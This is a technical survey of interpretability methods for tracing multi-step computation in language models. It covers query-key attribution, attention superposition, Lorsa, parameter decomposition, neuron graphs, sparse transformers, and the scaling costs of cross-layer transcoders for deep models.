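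Extending this to a CLT raises a further problem, which the XOR network illustrates. When the expression is true, raising e slightly in layer 1's input raises i by the same amount. The CLT has no active feature in layer 1, so its derivative there is zero, and matching derivatives one layer at a time would expose the missing step. But it would also penalize an early feature that correctly stands in for several layers that compute something jointly, because each of those layers also responds to its own input. Comparing how i responds to the original inputs instead would not detect the skipped step, because on the four true inputs a small change in a has exactly the same effect on i in the network as in the simplified shortcut.

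## Chains that pass through attention

An MLP works on one token position at a time, but the facts a model has to combine are usually at different positions. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to move information from the "Dallas" token to the last token, where it predicts the answer. A chain of steps therefore usually passes through attention heads. To explain a step that uses an attention head, researchers need to know what information the head copied and why it attended to the position it copied from.

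### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head's *query-key circuit* determines where it attends, and its *output-value circuit*, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from there. Researchers hold attention patterns fixed when they draw an attribution graph, so the graph can trace what a head copied but doesn't show why the head attended where it did.

For some prompts, an attribution graph leaves out the main part of the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge directly from a "Sally" feature on the earlier token to the output. The model evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why it attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting".

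The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The attribution graph traces this answer to the letter "B" in the list of options, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this gap makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts, and they introduce *query-key attribution* to fill it.

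### Query-key attribution

Suppose a head at position q, the *query* position, could attend to position k, the *key* position. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, its attention score is

s(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

A softmax over all key positions then turns the scores into attention shares. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each of the two stream vectors when the other stays fixed. If an SAE splits each vector into features,

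x_q = Σ_i a_i v_i + r_q and x_k = Σ_j b_j v_j + r_k

then multiplying out gives

s(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms with r_q or r_k

Here a_i and b_j are feature strengths, the v vectors are feature directions, and r_q and r_k contain the SAE's bias and error. Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that contribute most.

For example, suppose the second "Aunt" token has an "Aunt" feature of strength 2, and two features are active on "Sally".

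| Feature on "Sally" | Strength | Weight with "Aunt" | Contribution to score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 1.5 | 1 | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 |
| First name | 1 | 0.5 | 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1 |

The score for "Sally" is 4. If the text also mentions Bob, who is not an uncle, only the first-name feature is active at "Bob" and the score is 1. If these are the only two positions, "Sally" gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹), or 95% of the attention. Without the aunt-or-uncle feature, each name would get half.

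The first-name feature adds 1 to both scores, so it doesn't favour "Sally" over "Bob". Query-key attribution explains a position's score, but the share of attention that position receives also depends on the scores at competing positions. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at those positions by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the heads that copied "Sally" seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" only from the query-key circuits of the most important heads (3–10% of the total). The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When the researchers also froze the attention of all other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. This suggests that later heads normally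 compensate for the change, as in self-repair.

On the multiple-choice question, the important heads matched "correct answer" features on the key side with query-side features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. They also tended to attend to correct answers in general. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option supported this account. But the researchers could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

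Sometimes the model's answer depends on which heads carry a signal. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to confirm that a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. Both answers depend on fairly similar features on "banana", but different heads carry them. *Concordance heads* attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and *discordance heads* do so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer to "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of a step they had expected, in which the model works out the banana's colour before comparing it with the stated one.

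### Finding the heads behind an edge

Before explaining a head's attention, researchers need to know which heads carried a given edge. In a transcoder graph, one edge can cover many layers and include every sequence of heads in between. If at each of 10 layers a signal can go through any of 12 heads or skip attention, there are 13^10, or about 140 billion, possible sequences. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

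Kamath and colleagues avoid it by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then crosses at most one attention sublayer. The contribution of a single head, which they call its *head loading*, is

a_s a_t · A_(t,s) · (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s)

where s and t are the source and target features and A_(t,s) is the head's attention share between their positions. The cost is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may describe only the prompt under study. Persistent features also reappear at every layer, which is the repetition that cross-layer transcoders remove.

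### Explanations that depend on earlier hops

The "Aunt Sally" computation takes at least two *hops*, or moves of information between positions. The second "Aunt" can match "Sally" as an aunt's name only because an earlier head has copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". A trace must also explain why that earlier head attended to the first "Aunt". It did so because first-name features on "Sally" matched features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the word before.

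To explain one hop fully, a researcher has to explain the query, the key and the copied information. If each of these depends on a different earlier hop, there are three hops to explain one level back, nine two levels back and 243 five levels back. Real computations should involve fewer hops, since many inputs come directly from the tokens and several hops can share one input. A researcher who freezes attention follows only the copied information.

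*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the tokens alone would be misleading. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with an attention share of 0.87. Query-key attribution identified a Zambia feature on "a", which an earlier head had written there after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The later head tends to link places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the share fell to 0.08.

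A head's role on one prompt may also not reliably predict its role on others. Luger and colleagues found that one of the heads involved in answering multiple-choice questions has a more general function of helping the model repeat relevant content from earlier in the text. Another head has three apparently unrelated functions: it connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of long words, and line breaks.

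Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace such dependencies automatically. They split a head's W_QK into pairs of query and key directions and measure how much each earlier component writes along each direction. They remove these contributions one by one, starting with those with the largest estimated effect, until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions explain that step in the chain, and the researchers repeat the process for the heads that supplied them. They recompute the softmax after each removal, which accounts for competition between positions.

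The results suggest that the number of hops doesn't have to grow explosively. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, graphs for Gemma 2 2B averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. The graph for a task about choosing pronouns had only eight nodes and seven edges. However, only 31% of the contributions in Gemma had a written description that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random text, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small. The method also treats each MLP as a single component, so it can't show what happens inside one.

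### Attention spread across heads

Attention heads, like neurons, are flawed units of explanation because one head may do several jobs and several heads may share a single job. Researchers call this *attention superposition*. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for it in an 18-layer model by training sparse features that move information between positions using combinations of the model's heads. Restricting each feature to a single head required two to four times as many active features for the same reconstruction error.

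They also found signs that attention features extend across layers. A single SAE trained on heads from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs to reach the same error. The results are preliminary, and the comparison covers only one pair of layers.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) found that when GPT-2 completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", more than 40 attention heads are needed to account for 80% of the attribution from "large" to "small". Some of these heads may be redundant. The researchers then trained the model further to use as few attention connections as possible while keeping its prediction loss almost unchanged. The new model used 0.22% of the possible connections, and five heads accounted for the same share of the attribution.

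Across ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads per edge. Finding which heads carried the edges took minutes per graph instead of hours. But these simpler circuits are from the retrained sparse model, and the original model may work differently.

### Replacing attention as well as the MLPs

Another approach is to give attention its own sparse replacement, as transcoders do for MLPs. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call theirs *Lorsa*, for low-rank sparse attention. It replaces a layer's few heads with thousands of small ones, each of which reads one direction in the stream and writes one direction. The strength of Lorsa head h at position t is

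z_t = Σ_s A_(t,s) (w_V · x_s)

and the head adds z_t w_O to the output. Only the strongest heads at each position stay active, and training minimizes the difference between Lorsa's output and that of the original attention sublayer. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active per token.

A Lorsa head's strength is a sum over source positions, so researchers can see how much each position contributed. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues counted how many original attention heads it took to account for 90% of each Lorsa head. About half needed one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. Methods that decompose a network's weights can also find components that span several heads.

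Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the attention output unexplained, and 12.4% when it had to keep the original query and key weights. It therefore reconstructs the output better when it learns its own attention patterns, but a Lorsa head may then attend to a position for a different reason than the model does. Lorsa heads also aren't fully independent, because groups of them share query and key weights. Early attempts by He and colleagues failed to find Lorsa heads whose queries or keys depended on earlier Lorsa heads, the kind of link a multi-hop chain requires.

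Many Lorsa heads never become active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to a mismatch between randomly initialized weights and attention outputs, which lie mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Initializing Lorsa's weights within that subspace sharply reduced the number of inactive heads and improved reconstruction.

Lorsa and transcoders together replace both the attention and MLP sublayers. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs that the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University built this way for Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention node lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention.

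### Tracing a chess model

The most detailed study of a model with both parts replaced is *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). It examines a version of Leela Chess Zero that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. The model has 15 layers with 32 attention heads each, and its 64 tokens are the squares of the board. It scores a move from the final vectors of the piece's starting and destination squares, so attention has to bring the relevant information to those two squares.

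The team trained 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 Lorsa features for each layer, with 30 of each active per square. In every layer, the average length of the error was less than 0.3 times the average length of the original output, and the replacements explained more than 60% of the variance. Explained variance is the stricter measure because it excludes the part of the output that is the same for every input. Lorsa performed worst in the middle layers.

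To build their graphs, Lin and colleagues removed one feature's contribution from the residual stream, recomputed the later layers, and recorded the changes in the move's probability and in later features. They did not freeze attention, so the edges include effects on where later heads attend. However, an edge from layer 0 to layer 13 may cover any number of intermediate steps.

In the main example, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The model gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave another move, a pawn capture. The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 controls h7. Three similar Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry that information from d3 to h7. Cutting this connection in all three lowered the checkmate's probability to 23.4%, and subtracting twice their normal output lowered it to 0.7%.

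Lin and colleagues interpret the three features as cross-layer superposition. They did not block the earlier features' influence on the later ones, so the later features could also be amplifying the first. Subtracting twice a feature's output makes it negative, so the drop to 0.7% overstates how much the model normally relies on these features.

The checkmate also depends on Black's rook, which does not defend h7. A layer 0 feature marks the squares that the rook defends. When the researchers copied its activity to h7, as if the rook defended that square, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. Several later features on h7 also weakened:

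| Layer | Feature on h7 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Knight blocks the rook's protection | −100% |
| 1 | Queen check supported along a diagonal | −100% |
| 8 | Target for the queen | −100% |
| 13 | Pawn capture that gives check | −14.8% |
| 13 | Queen checkmate | −31.5% |

The team also tried to explain why the model didn't give the checkmate a higher probability. Removing the feature for White's pawn on g2 raised that probability to 90.6%, almost the same as removing the pawn from the board. The researchers argue that the pawn makes White's position look secure and so favours a cautious move. They traced part of the effect through a layer 10 feature for exchanging queens. But setting that feature to a negative strength raised the checkmate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 62 for removing the pawn feature, so most of the pawn's influence must take other routes.

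The chains in these examples are short. Lin and colleagues don't count the steps, but the rook example has four stages, in layers 0, 1, 8 and 13. The order of the layers suggests that these stages form a chain, but a single intervention doesn't establish that the layer 1 features caused the changes in layer 8. In another position, the chain has two attention hops. A layer 13 Lorsa feature carries the information that a knight can defend h7 to that square, and a layer 14 feature carries it on to the square where the knight should move.

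The model also solves 70.7% of puzzles that require checkmate in five moves, a sequence of nine moves counting both sides. The traced chains are all much shorter. The model may recognize many of these positions without working through the moves in order, or it may use longer chains that this method has not found.

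## Alternatives to transcoders

A transcoder graph describes a substitute for the model's MLPs, and the substitute may take different steps from the model. Researchers can reduce this risk by tracing the model's own weights or neurons, or by training a model that is easier to trace. They can also keep separately trained features but change the training so that features in neighbouring layers connect more clearly.

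### Splitting weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition* divides a network's weights into parts and identifies the few that matter on each token. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce a version called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. For each weight matrix W, they learn pairs of vectors u_c and v_c such that

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

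Each part u_c v_cᵀ is a *rank-one* matrix, which reads its input along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. If v_c is (1, 2) and u_c is (3, 0), the input (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with v_c, so the part writes 3 × (3, 0) = (9, 0). A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows superposition. Training keeps the remainder Δ small.

A second network estimates each part's *causal importance* on each token, a number g_c from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 has to stay. If the importance is 0, removing some or all of the part should leave the model's output unchanged. To test the estimates, the researchers multiply each part by a mask m_c, which can take any value between g_c and 1:

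W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

The remainder always has an importance of 0, so m_Δ can be anything from 0 to 1. Training penalizes changes in the model's next-token probabilities. It also penalizes importance, so that as few parts as possible count as important.

The choice of masks can affect which parts are labeled unimportant. Suppose part A raises a logit by 1 and part B lowers it by 1. Removing A alone would lower the logit by 1, but removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removes all the unimportant parts together could label both unimportant. VPD therefore requires the output to be preserved under every combination of removals. There are too many combinations to try, so training uses some random masks and some *adversarial* masks, which an optimizer selects to damage the output as much as possible.

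This rule also discourages memorization. Olah's transcoder could learn a feature for one common data point because the feature stayed off on all other inputs. In VPD, a mask can leave an unimportant part switched on, so a part that memorizes one input would disturb the output on others.

The method still doesn't handle redundancy. If A and B are each enough to produce an output, any removal of B leaves the output intact as long as A stays. The penalty on importance then favours listing only A, so the explanation leaves out B, the backup.

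### VPD on a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 had more than negligible importance. An average of 205 parts had some importance on each token. With only those parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

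Replacing all four MLPs with VPD raised the prediction loss less than replacing them with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders at the same sparsity, however the researchers counted active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each MLP separately. Training the transcoders on the final output as well eliminated VPD's advantage.

The retrained transcoders had a different weakness. The researchers trained some on inputs from the original residual stream and others on inputs that contained errors from earlier transcoders, then tested each kind on both types of input. The table shows how much the loss rose in each case.

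| Method | Tested on original inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PLTs trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| PLTs trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder that matched its MLP closely would do about equally well in both tests. These transcoders had instead learned to compensate for the specific errors present during training. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more robust, but their errors still accumulated. Each raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when it was the only replacement, and all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. VPD was never the most accurate method in its best setting, but its accuracy depended much less on how Bushnaq and colleagues tested it. That is encouraging for deeper models, although errors had only four layers over which to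 accumulate in these tests.

VPD also used roughly the same number of parts when given more capacity. In each of four versions, with capacities from half to four times that of the main one, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders used nearly all their available features, and many of the extra features in larger transcoders were splits of existing ones. In a small PLT, 57% of features had more than one match in a PLT eight times as large, compared with 2.7% for VPD across the same eightfold difference.

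VPD doesn't find the same parts every time, even though their number is stable. The closest matches between training runs with different random seeds had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for PLTs trained to match each MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, two researchers could trace the same computation through different parts and both be right, but it would be hard to tell whether either was wrong.

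The most serious problem is that many parts labelled unimportant are in fact important. The researchers gave the adversarial search more steps to find harmful masks and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. This divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
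| 320 | 40.2 |

With enough steps, the search finds combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal wrecks the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack. In a model with superposition, an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference from circuits that play no real role on the prompt. But they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, and they expect better training to make decompositions considerably more robust.

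### Tracing through the parts

In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To explain this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new importance values for the prompt. Without adversarial masks, six parts were enough. They form two short paths. One carries the information that a princess is female through attention in layer 3, and the other uses the layer 2 MLP to detect the verb. With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895, so they overstate the full model's confidence in the word.

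A short adversarial search on the remaining parts brought the probability below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the answer, but they don't account for how the model suppresses other answers. When the researchers included adversarial masks in the pruning, the graph grew to 150 parts, and an adversarial search still lowered the probability to 0.443. They expect the same problem in most methods that search for a small sufficient circuit, because few test removing only some of the discarded components.

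VPD has a clearer advantage for chains that pass through attention. It splits the query, key, value and output matrices the same way it splits the MLP matrices, and a single part can span several heads. For example, one query part and one key part together make several heads in layer 1 attend to recent tokens. Ablating the query part greatly reduced that attention.

On the text "< u , v", the model has to remember the open bracket to predict ">". The graph suggests that attention in layer 1 carries information about the bracket to "v". This helps activate a query in layer 2 that searches for an opening bracket. A graph with frozen attention would omit the link between the two layers, because the information from layer 1 affects where layer 2 attends. When the researchers ablated the graph's layer 1 attention output parts at "v" in the original model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547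 to 0.015. The same intervention in layer 2 reduced it to 0.02, and the model then favoured other kinds of closing bracket.

These results make the steps easier to find, but the chains are still long and complicated. The bracket graph contains 158 parts for a model with only four layers. VPD can group parts from different layers if they tend to matter on the same tokens, which could shorten a graph. One such group, for left angle brackets, includes parts from the attention value matrices of layers 1 and 2. But parts that matter together may compute something jointly or amplify one another, and the grouping doesn't distinguish these cases. The researchers rarely used grouping because most individual parts were already interpretable. They also caution that the arrows in their graphs are gradients, which describe one prompt and can underestimate the effect of saturated attention.

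### Tracing neurons directly

A simpler approach is to use the model's neurons and learn no new features. In the study that compared transcoder features with neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski also kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and set the rest to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate units, because neurons in these models can produce either sign. If y is the output of the pruned MLP, their replacement for the full output is

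ŷ = W y + b

where W is a square matrix that starts as the identity. They trained W and b on a mixture of reconstruction error and differences in the model's final predictions.

Without this correction, the pruned neurons in Gemma 3 4B had a reconstruction error larger than the variance of the MLP output, which is worse than always guessing the average output. With the correction, the replacement model's predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a model with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs much more accurately. The advantage in predictions also held for other models. Adding a direct linear path from the MLP's input improved the reconstruction further but not the predictions.

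Some of the advantage may come from training, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly on the model's output and gave the published transcoders no comparable training. The VPD comparison shows how much such training can matter. Still, the result is good evidence against treating reconstruction as the final goal. A dictionary can improve its reconstruction by representing activity that the model hardly uses, like the SAE that devoted 593 features to one largely irrelevant direction.

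Accurate predictions aren't enough either, because errors in different layers can cancel before the output. For tracing, it would be more useful to know whether the replacement responds to changes as the model does. The pruned neurons did well on this test even without the linear correction. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, their derivatives matched the full MLP's at least as closely as the transcoder's did, though the transcoder's match was weak.

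Neuron graphs also avoid the shortcut available to cross-layer transcoders, because a neuron writes only at its own layer. A graph that includes every neuron needs no error nodes, but it has too many nodes to read. With 10 to 100 active units per token, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs made with Gemma Scope transcoders.

Individual neurons are also harder to label than transcoder features. Their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret, but their weaker ones mixed more concepts. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One is active on "red" and "transparent", another on colours in general, and the third on words that sound like "red" or "ted". Some transcoder features combine a few of these neurons to represent red more cleanly. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature chosen for a phrase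 had that phrase in its strongest example 75.6% of the time, while the figure for neurons was close to zero.

Neurons can nonetheless help locate a mechanism in a fairly deep model. Shabalin and Piotrowski added a vector associated with distress to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and traced its effects to 41 neurons in layers 30 to 45. They then reversed and strengthened those neurons' outputs. The share of conversations in which the model seemed distressed fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general tests stayed the same. However, every neuron they selected had a direct edge from the added vector, so the experiment traced only one step. A longer chain would also include all the neurons that repeat or strengthen the same concept in successive layers.

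### Features that predict the next layer's features

Kaneko and colleagues keep a separate set of learned features at each layer but train them to predict the features at the next. In their *sparse-to-sparse* method, an encoder turns the stream vector h_t into a list of feature strengths z_t, and a decoder uses that list to predict the stream one layer later:

ĥ_(t+1) = W_dec z_t + b_dec

At first, training makes this prediction match the real stream, with 64 active features per token. A second stage reduces the number to 32 and works backwards from the output. The last layer's features learn to reproduce the model's next-token probabilities. The researchers then freeze them and train the layer before. They pass its predicted stream through the next layer's encoder to get ẑ_(t+1), and minimize

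‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖²

where z_(t+1) is what that encoder finds in the real stream. They repeat this for each earlier layer. An error in the stream now costs nothing if it leaves the next layer's features unchanged.

The resulting connections are more concentrated. In GPT-2 Large, a feature's five strongest connections to the next layer accounted for 54.5% of its total absolute weight, compared with 37.4% for crosscoders. Training directly encourages this concentration, so the steering results are more independent evidence. The researchers scaled each method's interventions to change the output by the same amount, and sparse-to-sparse features then had the largest effect on sentiment or truthfulness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task.

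Kaneko and colleagues also followed 20 chains of features across layers 14 to 17 of GPT-2 Large. A feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", had a clear successor at each step. One feature for speech split into features for what someone said and who said it, while a feature for local grammar gradually lost its successor. One-to-one matching tends to miss changes like these last two. The chains cover only three steps in a model with 36 layers.

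This training reduces the accumulation of errors but doesn't prevent it. If the predicted stream produced exactly the right features at the next layer, that layer's decoder would receive exactly the right input and earlier errors would disappear, but the match isn't perfect in practice. On the method's main measure of output quality, which replaces the stream at only one layer at a time, KL divergence averaged 0.048 across eight models, compared with 0.052 for SAEs trained end to end. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that when they use all the layers together, each one introduces an error that later layers inherit. With every layer replaced, the model lost accuracy, though less than with ordinary transcoders.

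Attention is another difficulty, because the encoder reads the stream at one token position, but the decoder has to predict the stream after a whole layer, including anything attention copies from other positions. The decoder can predict the copied information only if the encoder's position contains clues to it. The strongest connections may therefore show which features tend to follow one another on the same token, and miss the source of a feature that came from elsewhere in the text. A feature that lasts through 36 layers also needs a copy at every layer, as before.

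### Models built to be traced

Instead of searching for sparse units in a finished model, researchers can train a model that already has them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this with a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP computes

W_out · TopK(ReLU(W_in x))

where TopK keeps the eight most active neurons and sets the others to zero. With 8,192 neurons per layer and so few active at once, each neuron has an incentive to specialize. At most 40 MLP neurons are active on any token in the whole model, and a graph of them needs no reconstruction errors.

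Because of this sparsity, the model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to predict text as well as an ordinary model with 1,024. From 35 models of different widths and sparsity levels, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that an eightfold reduction in active neurons, from 64 to 8, requires MLPs only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same prediction loss. They hope this will make larger interpretable models practical, but all 35 models had five layers, so the experiment doesn't show how the extra width needed changes with depth.

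The neurons were much easier to interpret. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model correctly judged whether the neuron would be active on new examples 86.6% of the time (guessing would give 50%), compared with 60.5% for neurons in the ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

The circuits were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. When the researchers set all but eleven neurons to zero, the model kept 95% of that probability. Some of the eleven are first-layer neurons that respond to particular words, others in the first two layers represent hunger, and later ones promote verbs such as "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve 95% of the probability, and the median was 12.

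These circuits may be incomplete. Removing the eleven neurons left 20% of the original probability, so other neurons also contribute. Korznikov and colleagues did not test the circuits with adversarial removals, the test that the six-part explanation of "her" failed. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, while attention runs as usual and may perform part of the computation. The design does not prevent several layers from computing a feature together or repeating it.

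The model is more immediately useful for checking other methods, because researchers know its sparse units in advance. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on the third layer, giving it the correct numbers of total and active features. It reconstructed the MLP output with a normalized error of only 1%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest transcoder feature was 0.71. An SAE did worse, at 0.47. Accurate reconstruction therefore did not guarantee that the transcoder had found the model's own units, even under nearly ideal conditions.

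OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers restrict connections instead of activity. If most of the weights into a neuron are zero, a researcher has only a few possible inputs to check, whichever neurons are active. Korznikov and colleagues note that this approach also produces compact circuits. Either kind of sparsity has to be present during training. Retraining an existing model to make it sparse could change the computation that researchers wanted to trace, as may have happened in the version of GPT-2 with sparse attention.

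## The cost of a hundred layers

Researchers have tried most of the methods described so far on models with 40 layers or fewer. The largest open models have about twice as many, and the computing resources needed for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) grow much faster than the number of layers.

### How deep current models are

Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is probably still the deepest well-known open model, with 126 layers. Mistral Large, from the same year, has 88, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026).

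Since then, models have grown mostly in other ways. Nearly all of the largest open models are now *mixtures of experts*, in which a layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, but its model card, *Kimi K2.6*, lists only 61 layers.

Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues the open models of 2026. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, a StepFun model has 92, Tencent's Hy4 has 78, and the largest DeepSeek V4 has 61. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has the most, 108, but each of its layers contains only one component, while an ordinary layer contains both an attention sublayer and an MLP. Forty-eight of its layers contain experts, 12 contain attention, and 48 contain Mamba-2, another mechanism for passing information between tokens. Together they are equivalent to about 54 ordinary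 layers.

The leading developers of closed models don't publish these figures. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the launch of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their architecture and parameter count as undisclosed. Outsiders can make only rough estimates. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates depth partly from how long a model takes to produce its first token. On open models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates were off by about 53% on average. An error of that size on a 100-layer model would mean an estimate of 47 or 153 layers.

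### Counting decoders

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) has one decoder matrix, so a model with L layers needs L of them. In a CLT, the features that read at the first layer need a decoder for every layer, those at the second need one fewer, and so on. The total is

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

If each feature can write only to its own layer and the next four, the total falls to 5L − 10. This restriction might also remedy skipped steps. The table counts only layers that contain an MLP or experts, because a CLT predicts only MLP and expert outputs.

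| Model | Layers with an MLP or experts | Full CLT | Five-layer window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 136 | 70 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 48 | 1,176 | 230 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 1,953 | 300 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 4,371 | 455 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 8,001 | 620 |

The decoders also get bigger, because larger models have wider residual streams. Draye and colleagues gave their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B 65,536 features per layer. The model's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so each decoder has about 134 million parameters (65,536 × 2,048). The 136 decoders have 18.3 billion parameters, and the 16 encoders add 2.1 billion. The CLT is therefore more than 16 times as large as the model. PLTs with the same number of features would have 4.3 billion parameters.

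The stream in Llama 3.1 405B is eight times as wide. With the same ratio of features to dimensions, each decoder would have 64 times as many parameters, and there would be 59 times as many decoders. Together, the decoders would have about 69 trillion parameters, 170 times as many as the model. At two bytes per parameter, that is 137 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 1,700 Nvidia H100 processors before training begins. A five-layer window would cut the decoders to 5.3 trillion parameters, and PLTs would need 1.1 trillion. This assumes that the number of features should grow with the width of the stream. Nobody knows how many features a model of this size needs, but the 66 million assumed here is only about twice the size of the Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary.

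### Reducing the cost of training

Most of a CLT's features are inactive on any given token, but an ordinary matrix multiplication still multiplies their zeros by their decoder vectors. A *sparse kernel* is a routine that looks up and adds only the decoder vectors of the active features. *Gemma Scope 2* found that the computation needed for a CLT then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. This presumably requires the total number of active features to stay about the same. If a model with twice as many layers also needs twice as many active features, and each writes to twice as many layers, the computation still quadruples.

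Sparsity reduces running time by less than it reduces arithmetic, because graphics processors are very good at ordinary matrix multiplication. In tests by Draye and colleagues with 65,536 features, the sparse routine became faster only when fewer than about 100 were active. At that point it took as long as the ordinary routine while doing about 1/650 of the multiplications. Their software therefore starts with the ordinary routine and switches when the features become sparse enough. In the Llama run, fewer than 100 features were active by a third of the way through training.

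A sparse kernel doesn't reduce the number of parameters to store. Training on several processors usually gives each one a full copy of the model and a different share of the data, which fails when a copy doesn't fit in one processor's memory. *Feature sharding* instead gives each processor a different share of the features. All the processors work on the same text, each calculates what its own features write, and they add up the results. For the Llama CLT, the parameters take up about 41 gigabytes at two bytes each. A common training method also stores three more numbers per parameter, which brings the total to 163 gigabytes. One H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, but splitting the total across eight of them puts about 20 gigabytes on each.

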